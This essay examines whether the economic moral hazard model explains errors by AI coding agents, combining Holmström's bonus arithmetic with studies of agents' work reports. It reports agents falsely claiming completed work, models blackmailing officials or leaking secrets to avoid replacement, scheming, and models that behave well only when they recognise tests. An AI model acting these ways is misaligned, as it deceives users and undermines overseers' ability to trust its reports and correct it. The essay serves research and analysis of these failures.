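# Is Moral Hazard the Right Model for Errors by AI Agents?

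## How the moral hazard model works and what it assumes

Moral hazard can arise when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, and bears the result. The principal cannot observe what the agent does, and the two want different things, so the agent may work less, or differently, than the principal would like. Economists developed the idea for insurance, employment and company management, where the agent is usually a person. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser to pursue a task over many steps. It also does much of its work unobserved, and sometimes does it badly, and several researchers have proposed treating its errors as moral hazard. Whether the moral hazard model fits depends on what it assumes about the agent, and some of those assumptions are odd to make about software.

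*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary example from a collection of real programming sessions. A user's program kept failing because its database lacked some tables. The coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs software) added calls to a routine for creating the tables, and told the user that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back to the routine only after the user complained. The routine was discarding every piece of SQL, the language of database commands, because each piece began with a comment, so the added calls had not created the tables.

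Errors of this kind are common. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from separate sessions and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or failed to support. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of reports containing a falsehood may be lower. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for places where a developer pushed back. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 22.58% involved an AI agent misreporting the state of its own work.

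The user in the database case could explain the false report in several ways. One is honest incompetence, meaning the AI agent tried to do what the user wanted but misread its own code. Chance may also have played a part, since language models choose their words partly at random and a second attempt might have caught the comment lines. Another possible cause is training. If reports that sounded finished earned higher scores, the model learned to sound finished, which is a case of specification gaming (scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the measure stood for). A more worrying variant is a hidden disposition, a stable tendency from training that ordinary testing does not show, such as a habit of claiming success where nobody is likely to look. The agent may also have shirked, saving itself the trouble of starting the server and checking. Finally, some of the blame may belong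 to people, either to a company that gains more from confident reports than from correct ones or to the user, who was the overseer (the person who checks or approves the work) and relied on the agent's word.

Reading an agent's log rarely settles why it misreported its work. Tang and colleagues' procedure labelled the cause as not shown in the log for 48.17% of misreporting episodes, and the causes it did assign are shaky, since two human annotators agreed on them only 65% of the time. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and tune other agents, all nine of the final reports that the records contradicted had claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, and both an interest in looking good and a training process that favours good news would produce this pattern. In one case, GPT-5.6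 Sol reported that its final file produced the required output on both trial problems, though it had never run that version of the file. An employer who caught a contractor doing this would probably say that he had skipped the check to save himself the effort, an explanation that economists make precise in the moral hazard model.

### Effort that the principal cannot see

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) set out the version of the model that much later work starts from. An agent privately chooses an action, which together with luck determines a payoff. The principal sees only the payoff. The agent dislikes effort itself, so the two parties start out wanting different things. To influence the agent, the principal sets a rule in advance for how much of each possible payoff the agent gets. In Holmström's example, a repairman's care determines how long a machine will run, on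 average, before it breaks. The owner sees when the machine breaks but cannot tell whether the cause was a careless repair or bad luck.

The arithmetic is easiest with two outcomes and two levels of effort. Suppose success is worth 120 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. The task succeeds with probability 2/3 if the agent makes an effort and 1/3 if he does not. Effort costs him 10, meaning he would want at least 10 to make up for it. He has no money to lose, so his pay cannot go below zero. Assume he has no better offer and does not mind risk, so he cares only about his average pay minus the cost of effort.

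A flat wage buys nothing here. The agent gets it either way and saves himself 10 by not trying, so the principal does best to pay zero and accept one chance in three of 120, which is worth 40 on average. Now let her pay a bonus *b* on success only. With effort the agent expects (2/3)*b* − 10, and without it he expects (1/3)*b*. He tries if

(2/3)*b* − 10 ≥ (1/3)*b*, that is, if (1/3)*b* ≥ 10, so *b* ≥ 30.

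At a bonus of 30, the agent's expected pay is 2/3 × 30 = 20, which leaves him 10 after the cost of effort. The principal expects 2/3 × (120 − 30) = 60. At a bonus of 29, he is slightly better off idle, so she offers the bonus without getting any effort in return.

| Arrangement | Chance of success | Expected pay | Agent keeps | Principal nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
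| Bonus of 29 | 1/3 | 9.67 | 9.67 | 30.33 |
| Bonus of 30 | 2/3 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Principal can see effort and pays 10 for it | 2/3 | 10 | 0 | 70 |

The agent gets a surplus of 10 because his pay cannot go below zero. If he could lose money, the principal could pay him 20 on success and collect 10 from him on failure. The gap between the two outcomes would still be 30, which gives him his incentive to try, but his expected pay would fall to 10 and she would net the full 70. In Holmström's 1979 model, the loss comes from the agent's dislike of risk. Pay that varies with the outcome is worth less to him than its average, and the principal has to make up the difference. In the numerical version of the repairman story, the repairman puts in half as much effort under the best available contract as he would if the owner could watch him.

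Sometimes the principal does better to accept low effort. If success were worth only 50, effort would add about 16.7 to the expected result at a cost of 10, so it would be worth making. But the bonus scheme would cost the principal 20, more than the 16.7 she would gain, so she would do better not to offer the bonus.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a gold mine example with the same odds and an effort of 10, and gives 100 as the smallest sufficient bonus. If the 10 is a cost in dollars, the inequality gives a bonus of 30 here too, and a bonus of 100 would fit a cost of about 33. The 100 may be a mistake, but the paper's point still holds because the employer's profit rises with either bonus.

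Holmström's main result in 1979 was that any further signal about what the agent did, however imperfect, allows a better contract. Suppose the principal also receives a work log that looks orderly 90% of the time after real effort and 30% of the time after none, whether or not the task succeeds. She pays only when the task succeeds and the log looks orderly. The agent's chance of payment is 0.6 with effort and 0.1 without, so a bonus of 20 is enough to make effort worthwhile, and his expected pay drops to 12. She nets 68, close to what she would net if she could see everything he did.

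The agent in the basic model deceives nobody. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains that the two parties have the same information when they sign, including each other's preferences and the odds, and that this is what makes the problem one of moral hazard. The principal can forecast what the agent will do even though she cannot watch him. The agent makes no report, because the principal learns the outcome without inspecting anything and bases his pay on it. The database user got a report first and learned the outcome only by restarting the server. An economist can add false reports and costly inspection to the model, but the basic model has no false report, which is what needs explaining in the database case.

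### The assumptions behind the bonus

The bonus of 30 works because of four assumptions, and the easiest way to see what each contributes is to remove it.

The model assumes that effort gives the agent disutility. Without it, he has no reason to hold back, so a flat wage is enough. Holmström mentions an extreme case in a footnote, where effort brings no disutility up to a ceiling that the agent cannot exceed. This agent works at the ceiling for a flat wage, and the principal loses nothing to moral hazard. The agent may still fail often, but only because the ceiling is low, and a bonus cannot raise it.

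The agent also has to value the wage. Someone with no use for money would behave the same whether the bonus was 30 or 3,000. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to the prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, starts from the premise that people respond to material incentives and cites considerable evidence for it. It adds that many of the theory's results also hold for agents who are unselfish or less than fully rational. The theory can therefore handle a wider range of motives, but the agent must still have some motive that a reward can affect.

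The model assumes that the agent's choice affects the probability of success. If he succeeds one time in three whatever he does, the principal gains nothing by paying him to choose differently. The model also assumes that the agent would have chosen differently if the payoffs had been different.

Finally, both sides need foresight. The agent acts before any bonus arrives, so he has to understand the contract and work out what he can expect from each choice. The principal has to know his cost of effort and the odds, or she will set the wrong bonus. If she underestimates his cost as 5, she offers a bonus of 15. He then collects an expected 5 without making the effort, and she nets 35, less than if she had offered no bonus. In later versions of the theory, a bonus for one measurable task can pull effort away from others, or the wish to keep a job can take the place of the bonus. These versions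 still need an agent who looks ahead and wants something.

### Hidden action and hidden type

So far the principal has known what kind of agent she hired but not what he does. Economists distinguish this from adverse selection, or hidden type, where candidates differ before hiring in ways the principal cannot see. Suppose, with the same numbers, that neither of two candidates can vary his effort, but one succeeds 2/3 of the time and the other 1/3. Their results look exactly like effort and shirking, but a bonus will not change how either man works. It may still help the principal by attracting only the good candidate. If each could earn 15 elsewhere, an offer of 30 paid only on success is worth 20 on average to the good candidate, who accepts, and 10 to the poor one, who goes elsewhere.

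Actual pay schemes tend to affect both how hard people work and who takes the job. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes Edward Lazear's study of an auto-glass company that switched from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the rise came from the average worker responding to the new pay, and the other half came from selection, as more productive workers chose to work there. Without data on individual workers, an observer could easily have credited the whole gain to effort.

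For AI agents, Rauba and colleagues distinguish private information about the agent's type before delegation from unobserved actions after it. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) combines both in a single model of an AI agent for hire. The AI agent has a type *θ* and picks an action *a*, at a cost *c*(*θ*, *a*) to itself. The type, the action and some luck produce a result worth *Z*(*θ*, *a*). The client sees only *Z* and pays an amount *p*(*Z*) that depends on it, so the AI agent's payoff is *p*(*Z*) − *c*(*θ*, *a*). A client who gets a poor result cannot tell whether the type or the action was to blame.

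### How training and deployment strain the assumptions

To train the model behind an AI agent, a developer starts with a very large set of numbers, called weights, and adjusts them, first so that the model predicts text well and then so that it does what people want. Tang and colleagues describe two common signals for this second step: human judges' preferences between answers, and automatic checks such as whether code passes its tests. The training algorithm uses the resulting score, called a reward, to change the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In deployment, surrounding software gives the model a prompt with the instructions and material for the task, passes its commands to tools and returns the results. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The developer ordinarily holds the weights fixed during deployment, so each session starts from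 the same point, plus any notes the last one left on file. The developer may later train a new version on records of old sessions.

The bonus example fits AI agents poorly, because the company or its customer pays for the computing time when an agent runs one more test. Zhang and colleagues treat computing as a cost that the AI agent itself bears, and assume that the agent maximises its own profit. They expect moral hazard to carry over from people to AI agents because it arises wherever information is incomplete, whatever the participants are like. But moral hazard needs more than incomplete information. The agent in the example shirks because trying costs him 10. Training might give an AI agent something that works like a cost, perhaps a tendency to prefer short routes to an answer. One would then have to find out whether a reward can outweigh that tendency, as a bonus outweighs tiredness.

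The wage is harder to identify. The closest equivalent is the reward in training, but that works by changing the model's weights, and it does so before the user's task begins. A user can promise payment in the prompt, and this could change the model's behaviour even if the model stands to gain nothing, because it has learned from human writing how people respond to such promises.

The assumption that the agent chooses its effort is easier to accept, at least partly. GPT-5.6 Sol could have run its final file, and doing so would have made its report more likely to be true. But two sessions with the same prompt can differ only because the AI samples its words at random. In that case, an apparent difference in effort is actually luck, which the moral hazard model treats separately.

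It is doubtful that either side has the foresight the model assumes. An AI agent can anticipate only terms that are in its prompt or that it learned in training, and users seldom state any in their prompts. The principal needs to know the agent's cost and odds to calculate the figure of 30. Rauba and colleagues note that anyone with access can print out an AI model's weights but that working out what they compute is difficult, so even the company that trained the agent could not simply look up its cost and odds.

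It is also unclear how hidden an AI agent's actions are. The surrounding software can record every command the agent issues, which is a fuller record than most employers have of a human worker. Of 395 disputed claims that AI agents had already admitted were wrong or unsupported, Yang and colleagues could identify the discrepancy from such records in 339. But Rauba and colleagues stress that when one AI agent supervises others, some information stays hidden, including the text each has read and often the reasoning behind its answers. Reading long logs also takes time that users hoped to save by delegating the work. An action that the principal could check but does not causes the same problem as a hidden one, though it may be easier to fix.

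Fixed weights also blur the line between action and type. If an AI agent's conduct in a session follows from its weights, its prompt and random sampling, then a habit of claiming success exists before the user hires the agent and is therefore part of its type. Yet the habit shows only in what the agent does out of sight, where economists would look for hidden action. Copies of one model share their weights, so a user who starts a new session gets the same type again.

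## The view that AI agents do face moral hazard

Several researchers think the model fits AI agents well enough to be useful. Rauba and colleagues make the fullest case. They look mainly at systems in which one AI agent divides a task, hands each part to a subordinate AI agent and combines the results. They treat the supervising agent as the principal, but apply the same reasoning to a person who delegates to an AI agent. They argue that delegation creates a principal-agent problem if the principal lacks information that the agent has and the two have different goals. If the goals matched, the missing information would do no harm, because the subordinates would report truthfully.

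That last step assumes the agent is competent. An AI agent that misreads its own code will report falsely even if its goals match its user's exactly, so a false report is not in itself evidence that the agent has a goal that differs from the user's.

### What the supervisor cannot see

Rauba and colleagues list three sources of hidden information: the context window (the limited text that a model can take in at once), the hard-to-interpret weights and the model's reasoning. Each subordinate fills its window with its own instructions, files and tool results, and the supervisor sees none of this unless the subordinate passes it on. Many models write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, but the supervisor usually gets only the answer and an explanation written afterwards, which may not match how the model reached the answer. The problem would grow if models reasoned in internal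 numbers instead of words, and some researchers have already built models that do.

Rauba and colleagues think it would be impractical for the supervisor to demand to see everything. By January 2026, they note, models could complete tasks that take a person about five hours, up from about 30 minutes a year earlier, and a person might need longer to follow every step than to do the task. A supervising AI agent has more time, but its context window cannot hold everything that several subordinates have read. It could go through the material in pieces, though language models tend to lose information in long texts. Rauba and colleagues add that if watching took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate at all.

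This goes too far, since people also delegate for speed and skill, and checking work often takes much less effort than doing it. The user with the missing database tables, for example, restarted a server and found that the repair had failed. Still, it is hard to deny that much of what AI agents do goes unread.

It is less clear that the three sources hide actions. A context window hides what an AI agent has learned, and the weights hide what kind of agent it is. Unshown reasoning is closest to hidden effort, because the supervisor cannot tell how carefully the AI agent thought. The agent's commands are logged, so the argument for hidden action depends heavily on how much effort it takes to read the log.

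### Evidence that the goals diverge

The older, theoretical argument for divergent goals was that a system given one goal may adopt others as a means to it. Rauba and colleagues now point to experiments, mainly those in *Agentic Misalignment* by Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic. In simulated settings, models learned that they faced replacement or that their goals conflicted with those of the people in charge. In at least some cases, models from every developer in the study blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Rauba and colleagues conclude that this behaviour can be avoided only when a model faces neither a conflict of goals nor a threat.

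These experiments show what models can do once a conflict exists. They are weaker evidence about how often conflicts arise in ordinary work, because the experimenters wrote the conflict into the scenario. Nobody had threatened to replace the coding agent that reported working database tables, and it had no obvious secret to protect. For moral hazard to explain errors like that one, there must be a milder and more common divergence, such as a tendency to economise on work.

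### Effort without tiredness

Holders of this view argue that economic models of agents can apply to software even though it does not get tired. Economists describe an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and claim only that the agent behaves as if it were maximising the function's expected value. Rauba and colleagues call rationality a deliberate simplification even for people, and think it suits AI agents better because developers train them to optimise an objective.

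Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, likewise treat an AI agent that pursues a goal as maximising some kind of utility. They find it natural for this utility to rise with the quality of the work and fall with the computing resources it uses. Those resources are usually measured in tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model reads or writes, but time can count too. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, observes that verifying a claim or flagging a risk uses tokens, time and compute, while the benefit often goes to another AI agent.

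The bonus example carries over with tokens in place of money. Suppose an AI agent can run a test that takes 10,000 tokens and raises the chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3, and suppose it behaves as if success were worth *v* tokens. It runs the test if

(1/3)*v* ≥ 10,000, that is, if *v* ≥ 30,000.

When *v* is 24,000, the agent skips the test, and its user is no better off than an employer whose worker shirks. The calculation does not involve tiredness or greed.

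This kind of explanation comes too easily, because for any fixed behaviour one can write a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the AI agent does and 0 to everything else. An AI agent that skipped the test because running it never came up in its reasoning would also fit a *v* of 24,000. That value explains the behaviour only if it predicts what the AI agent does when the terms change. Here the test is worth 8,000 tokens to the AI agent, so it should run the test if that takes 7,000 tokens and skip it if that takes 9,000. If it skips the test however few tokens the test takes, the user is dealing with a habit or a blind spot.

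There is some evidence that language models choose consistently. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites five studies in which models' choices were consistent with maximising expected utility. But Hadfield and Koh doubt that economists can put AI agents into existing economic models just by changing a label, and they note that other researchers have questioned whether language models' preferences are stable. In a 2024 test of strategic economic reasoning, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing. In another test, almost all the models barely beat guessing on profit-maximisation problems. Those scores are out of date. In an experiment by Malenfant, an AI agent can pay for information that helps another agent, and several 2026 models switch choices close to the point that their payoffs predict.

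Another of Hadfield and Koh's reasons has held up better. Developers train a model on an objective, but they cannot be sure what the resulting model pursues. One model that was further trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which would be hard to predict from the training objective. The same doubt applies to Rauba and colleagues' defence of rationality, because optimising a model for an objective does not necessarily produce a model that optimises for it.

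### Who bears the cost of tokens

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen go further and assume, as Zhang and colleagues do, that an AI agent maximises its own profit. They admit that this partly conflates AI agents with the companies that provide them, but argue that an agent may face the company's trade-off by design or learn it in training. They also expect AI agents to become more rational, which would make the assumption more accurate.

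Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the decline to two design changes. The model began to decide for itself how long to think, and a new effort setting defaulted to a middle level. In Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's view, the result was that the provider made more profit and the user got worse work.

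The example shows that a developer can build something like a cost of effort into an AI agent. But people at Anthropic made the changes, and any saving went to the company. When providers secretly use less compute to save money, the moral hazard is a familiar one, which *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models as a hidden choice of language model and token budget.

Billing by the token makes it still harder to say whose cost this is. Zhang and colleagues warn that when clients pay per token, AI agents have an incentive to write artificially long responses, much as a lawyer may pad billable hours. But the company's interest in length depends on the pricing, since tokens bring in income under per-token billing and are only an expense under a flat subscription. The model's weights are the same under both plans, and it has no information about which one the user is on unless its prompt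 mentions the pricing. If an AI agent wrote at the same length under both plans, that would suggest the interest in tokens was the company's rather than the agent's.

### Hanson, Carlier and Davidson

An earlier dispute concerned how much economics can predict about AI agents that have interests of their own. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as fewer complaints to the police, at the expense of what people really want. Some would also seek influence for themselves, until people lost control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was a claim about agency problems, and that the large literature on them did not support it.

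Hanson's argument depends on agency rents, the amount an agent earns beyond what it would take to hire him if the principal could see everything. In the bonus example, the rent is the 10 that the agent keeps after the cost of his effort. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so that people who get twice as much from their agents also lose about twice as much. He thought Christiano's scenario required losses large enough to leave people worse off than before. Research on agency has found that agency problems get worse when, for example, outcomes are noisier or agents can coordinate more easily, but it has not found that smarter agents make them worse. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents and typically produce modest rents. Hanson asks his readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the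 child would do worse with more capable ones.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano about this, and he said that his scenario did not need unusually high rents. In his scenario, the damage comes later, when AI systems that have grown rich on ordinary rents compete or fight with people. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, which is a terrible harm but not part of the employee's rent.

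Carlier and Davidson also doubted that existing results carry over to AI. Conclusions depend heavily on the details of each model, and they quoted a textbook on how few general results there are about the best contract. Most models assume that a court will enforce whatever the parties sign, an assumption that would fail if AI systems became too powerful to punish. As Hanson says, the agents in the models may be perfectly rational, but the principals usually are too, and they know every action open to the agent. After an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist they consulted, said it would be easy to model a principal who rewards a harmful action because she does not know it exists. He suggested that economists give such cases little attention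 because the conclusion follows so directly.

Hanson replied in the comments under their post that he had not called the literature strong evidence against high rents, and had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. He dismissed brittleness and limited scope as complaints that anyone could make about any theory. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it mattered much. He also said a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand.

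Hanson is right that sensitivity to assumptions does not make a theory worthless. But his argument defines an agent as someone you pay, and claims that an AI system that uses real resources must be paid like any other agent. At present that money goes to the companies that supply the model and the computers. Carlier and Davidson think the missing wage makes little difference, because compute could replace it and an AI agent could use the surplus for its own purposes. This would require an AI agent that can keep compute and has some use for it. They note that a system can hardly carry rents forward if its operator switches it off after each run. The coding agents in the earlier examples are much closer to that case, since they keep no spare tokens when a session ends early.

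### Hidden type or hidden action

Even where both of Rauba and colleagues' conditions hold, there is only a principal-agent problem, which is all their paper's title claims. Moral hazard is a kind of principal-agent problem that also requires an agent who would choose differently if offered different terms. Suppose a thermostat in a locked cabinet is set to 22 degrees, and the tenant of the flat wants 20. She cannot see the setting, and on an "as if" reading the thermostat has a goal that differs from hers. But offering it a bonus would not change the setting, so she needs someone to open the cabinet.

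Rauba and colleagues' main case is scheming, which they define as deliberately withholding, distorting or shaping information to advance a goal the principal does not share. They divide it into two kinds, using terms from AI safety research. In covert subversion, which they class as moral hazard, the AI agent already acts against the principal and hides it. In deferred subversion, the agent behaves well for now to win trust and autonomy that it can use later. They class this as adverse selection because the agent misleads the principal about its type. They concede that the line between moral hazard and adverse selection is "less clear" than in economics, since nobody has settled what it means to enter a contract with an AI model. They suggest treating public release as the moment of signing.

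A single case can fall on both sides of that line. Suppose a model behaves well in every test because it recognises the tests, then starts copying customers' data to an outside server a week after release. Rauba and colleagues' scheme would class this as adverse selection until the release and moral hazard afterwards, although the model's weights and disposition never changed. Their example of moral hazard after release, an AI agent that withholds what it has learned, also fits awkwardly. Holmström's repairman hides how carefully he worked, whereas an AI agent that doesn't report a fault it has found is hiding a fact. Economists can model that too, but the principal's problem is then to get the agent to reveal what it knows.

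The classification matters because the remedies differ. Rauba and colleagues recommend better monitoring and feedback on outcomes for hidden actions, and stronger screening for hidden types. Either could help with the model that copies data. A test it did not recognise might have exposed it before release, and someone reading the logs might catch it afterwards. Monitoring might also deter it. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to work out whether they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour accordingly. A model that misbehaves only when it expects nobody to look can have a fixed disposition, but its conduct still depends on the principal's terms. Moral hazard describes that part of its behaviour reasonably well, even if paying it would have no effect.

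## The view that most errors are incompetence or noise

A model that misbehaves only when it expects not to be observed must have some motive that makes observation matter to it. The coding agent that reported working database tables may have had no such motive and simply misread its own code, in which case no incentive the user could have offered would have made it read the code more accurately.

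In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) argues that incentive design, the part of agency theory that includes the bonus, often addresses the wrong problem. He accepts that AI agents raise familiar difficulties, such as knowing things their users don't. But he thinks human agents who do harm are usually badly motivated, like a chief executive who benefits himself at the shareholders' expense, while AI agents often do harm because they lack competence. His example is a customer service agent that gives out wrong information about a company's policies because the situation is unfamiliar. He expects such failures on new or complex tasks, particularly those unlike anything in the model's training data.

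Kolt writes "often" and gives no count, so the claim that most errors are of this kind goes further than he does. He also doesn't think AI agents are loyal. He writes that they can deceive and manipulate users, and might use confidential information to train new models that the user never asked for. He finds this unsurprising because profit-making companies build the most advanced agents.

### Agents without a stake

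Kolt's argument about pay starts from a remark by the law professor Mark Lemley and his co-author Bryan Casey that robots do not necessarily care about money and "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A fine will not affect a delivery robot that minimises its travel time unless the designer includes the fine in the robot's calculation, for example as extra minutes of delay. *Liability for Robots*, a law and economics paper, starts from a similar premise, that robots are "insensitive to threats of legal liability", and stresses that the legal incentives that make people careful need reshaping for robots.

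The remark shows only that money is the wrong incentive. A support agent built to maximise the number of tickets it closes would ignore a cash bonus, but it might close tickets without solving the customers' problems. It would do this because of what it pursues, however competent it was. The remark also fits robots with an explicit objective better than it fits language models, given Hadfield and Koh's doubts about what a trained model pursues. Kolt concludes cautiously that the self-interest lawyers and economists rely on is "arguably absent" in AI agents, so pay for performance does not readily carry over.

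Legal scholars used to be surer that computers do not pursue their own interests. Kolt quotes Margaret Jane Radin, who wrote in 2000 that computers "do not embezzle", and Anthony Bellia, who wrote in 2001 that a bot is not a utility maximiser. He points out that both wrote long before the recent advances in AI. He finds "only limited (though growing) evidence" that current AI agents pursue self-interest.

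Kolt had used the same words in the 2025 preprint of *Governing AI Agents*, and the footnote cites the same four works in both versions. All four first appeared before 2025, so they do not include the blackmail experiments by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, and "limited" is a judgement on fairly old evidence. In a neighbouring sentence, the preprint said that AI agents failed to act in a user's interests "in many instances", while the published article said that they "might" fail to. Kolt became more cautious about how often AI agents fail their users, but his confidence that they lack self-interest did not change.

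### Why a bonus does not help

In the bonus example, where success was worth 120 to the principal, the smallest bonus that works is the cost of effort divided by what effort adds to the chance of success:

*b* ≥ 10 ÷ (2/3 − 1/3) = 30.

If effort costs the agent nothing, the numerator is zero and so is the required bonus. The principal pays nothing and nets 2/3 × 120 = 80. If she offers the bonus of 30 anyway, she pays 20 on average and gets no more successes. This assumes the agent has a little goodwill and so chooses to try, since with no effort cost and no bonus its payoff is the same either way.

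If the agent's choices do not change the odds of success, the bottom of the fraction is zero, and no bonus is large enough to influence those choices, even if the agent badly wants the money. The principal nets 40 if she pays nothing but 30 if she promises 30 for success, because the bonus only rewards luck. As the second row of the table shows, a bonus stops being worthwhile well before the agent's effect on the odds falls to zero.

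| What effort does | Smallest bonus that works | Principal nets with it | Principal nets with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 10, raises success from 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Costs 10, raises success from 1/3 to 1/2 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Costs 10, leaves success at 1/3 | None | – | 40 |
| Costs nothing, raises success from 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

An incompetent agent can still improve. Suppose a better tool or a clearer manual would raise the chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3 for an agent that is already doing its best. The principal would gain 40 per task, so the improvement would be worth up to that much per task. But the money would go to the toolmaker or the developer, who do respond to payment.

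One could also try to make pay an effective incentive by giving the AI agent something to lose. Kolt thinks this may become technically feasible but could be counterproductive, and he quotes a warning from the philosopher Matthew Oliver. A program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, so its makers would create the problem that agency law tries to solve.

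The numbers support Oliver's claim. Suppose effort means running tests that use computing worth 10. If the AI agent has no stake, the principal pays for the computing, the agent runs the tests, and she nets 80 − 10 = 70. If the agent instead pays for the tests out of a budget that it wants to keep, it is in the same position as the original worker. The principal then has to offer a bonus of 30 and nets 60, and the agent keeps 10, which it had no use for when it had no stake.

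This assumes that the AI agent had no interests to begin with. If training had already given it some, a stake could bring them closer to the principal's, as shares are supposed to do for a chief executive. A stake could also be used to pay damages. Oliver discusses giving AI programs legal personality and assets of their own, which would at least give the people they harm something to claim.

### Honest agents who err

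Kolt acknowledges in a footnote that Hendry (2002) made a similar observation about people in *The principal's other problems*. Hendry extended agency theory to honest, dutiful agents and found that its predictions stayed essentially the same, with one exception. He suggested that effects people commonly attribute to self-seeking may come from the agency relationship itself.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a web designer to make her site faster, and he removes the product photographs. The site loads quickly, but sales fall. He may have taken the easy route, or he may have sincerely thought she wanted this. Either way, she will describe the job more carefully next time, look at the work before she pays, and prefer a designer with a good record.

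Hendry's result means that hidden information and disappointing results are poor evidence of shirking, since honest agents produce them too. But it also means that Kolt's contrast between motivation and competence will often not show up in the results, so one has to look for cases where the two explanations predict different things.

When agents mean well but make mistakes, the obvious remedies are to train them, give them easier work or explain better what the principal wants. None of these depends on the agents wanting a reward. Better explanation addresses the principal's own failings, because a capable and willing agent can still do the wrong thing if the instructions leave too much open. The subtitle of Hendry's paper pairs this problem, "the specification of objectives", with "honest incompetence".

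Kolt works through such a case when he discusses an agent's authority. A user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction does not specify the platform, the kinds of transaction the agent may enter into, or which customers it may target and how. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, requires an agent in this position to make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants, and an agent must sometimes ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train "humble" AI agents that are uncertain about their principal's goals and therefore more likely to ask. He also notes that answering questions takes up time that the principal hoped to save. He is also doubtful about monitoring and enforcement, for different reasons.

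### What errors should look like

Errors caused by noise should vary more between runs than errors caused by incompetence, though the two are usually lumped together. An AI agent that fails because it sampled an unlucky word early on may well succeed on a second run from the same prompt, but if it fails because its training never covered how a certain database treats comments, it will probably fail the same way every time. Errors that vary between runs are therefore evidence of noise, and they count against a fixed gap in knowledge as much as against a fixed hidden goal.

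Distinguishing noise from incompetence also helps a user decide whether to rerun an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds one time in three and its failures are independent of each other. A user who can recognise a working result and runs the agent three times has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of getting at least one. If the agent lacks the necessary knowledge, all three runs will probably fail.

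The view also predicts that an agent's error rate does not depend on the stakes. An agent already doing its best should do no better when the user promises a reward or says that a lot depends on the result. A test of this prediction has to raise the stakes without telling the agent more about the task. If the user mentions that the program will run in a hospital, the agent learns which faults matter, and a conscientious employee would also change his work on hearing that. A promise of payment conveys less of this information, so it is a better test.

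If most errors come from incompetence, they should also cluster on hard or unfamiliar tasks. This pattern alone would be weak evidence, because hard tasks usually take more effort, which gives a shirking agent more to gain by skimping on them. A better test is a task that is tedious but easy, such as checking whether 400 links on a website still work. A shirker would skip some of the links, while an honest but limited agent should do well on them and badly on a short question about an obscure programming language. However, a long job can overflow the model's context window, and the resulting gaps would look like skimping.

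### A preference for looking finished

Ignorance of the policy explains why Kolt's customer service agent could not give the right answer, but not why it gave a wrong one instead of saying that it did not know. Training may have taught it that a definite answer scores better than an admission of ignorance. Training could likewise have taught a coding agent to report success without running a check that might reveal a failure. To the user this would look like ordinary carelessness, and anyone sorting errors by cause would probably classify it as incompetence.

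All of the false reports in AgentSWE were claims of completion, which seems to support this suspicion. If these were innocent mistakes, one might expect an AI agent to sometimes report failure when it had succeeded.

But honest agents can also produce a lopsided pattern of errors because of when they stop checking their work. Suppose an AI agent is equally likely to mistake a working program for a broken one and a broken program for a working one. When it wrongly thinks the program is broken, it keeps going, runs the program again and will probably discover that it was fine. When it wrongly thinks the program works, it stops and writes its report. Nearly all the mistakes left in final reports will therefore be overly optimistic, even though the agent's judgement isn't biased in either direction. Similarly, students who proofread their essays hand them in with only the errors they failed to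 notice, and we don't infer that they meant to hide those errors.

This reply is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never run the file it vouched for and so had no result to misread. It might still have confused the file with an earlier version that it had run, a mistake people also make.

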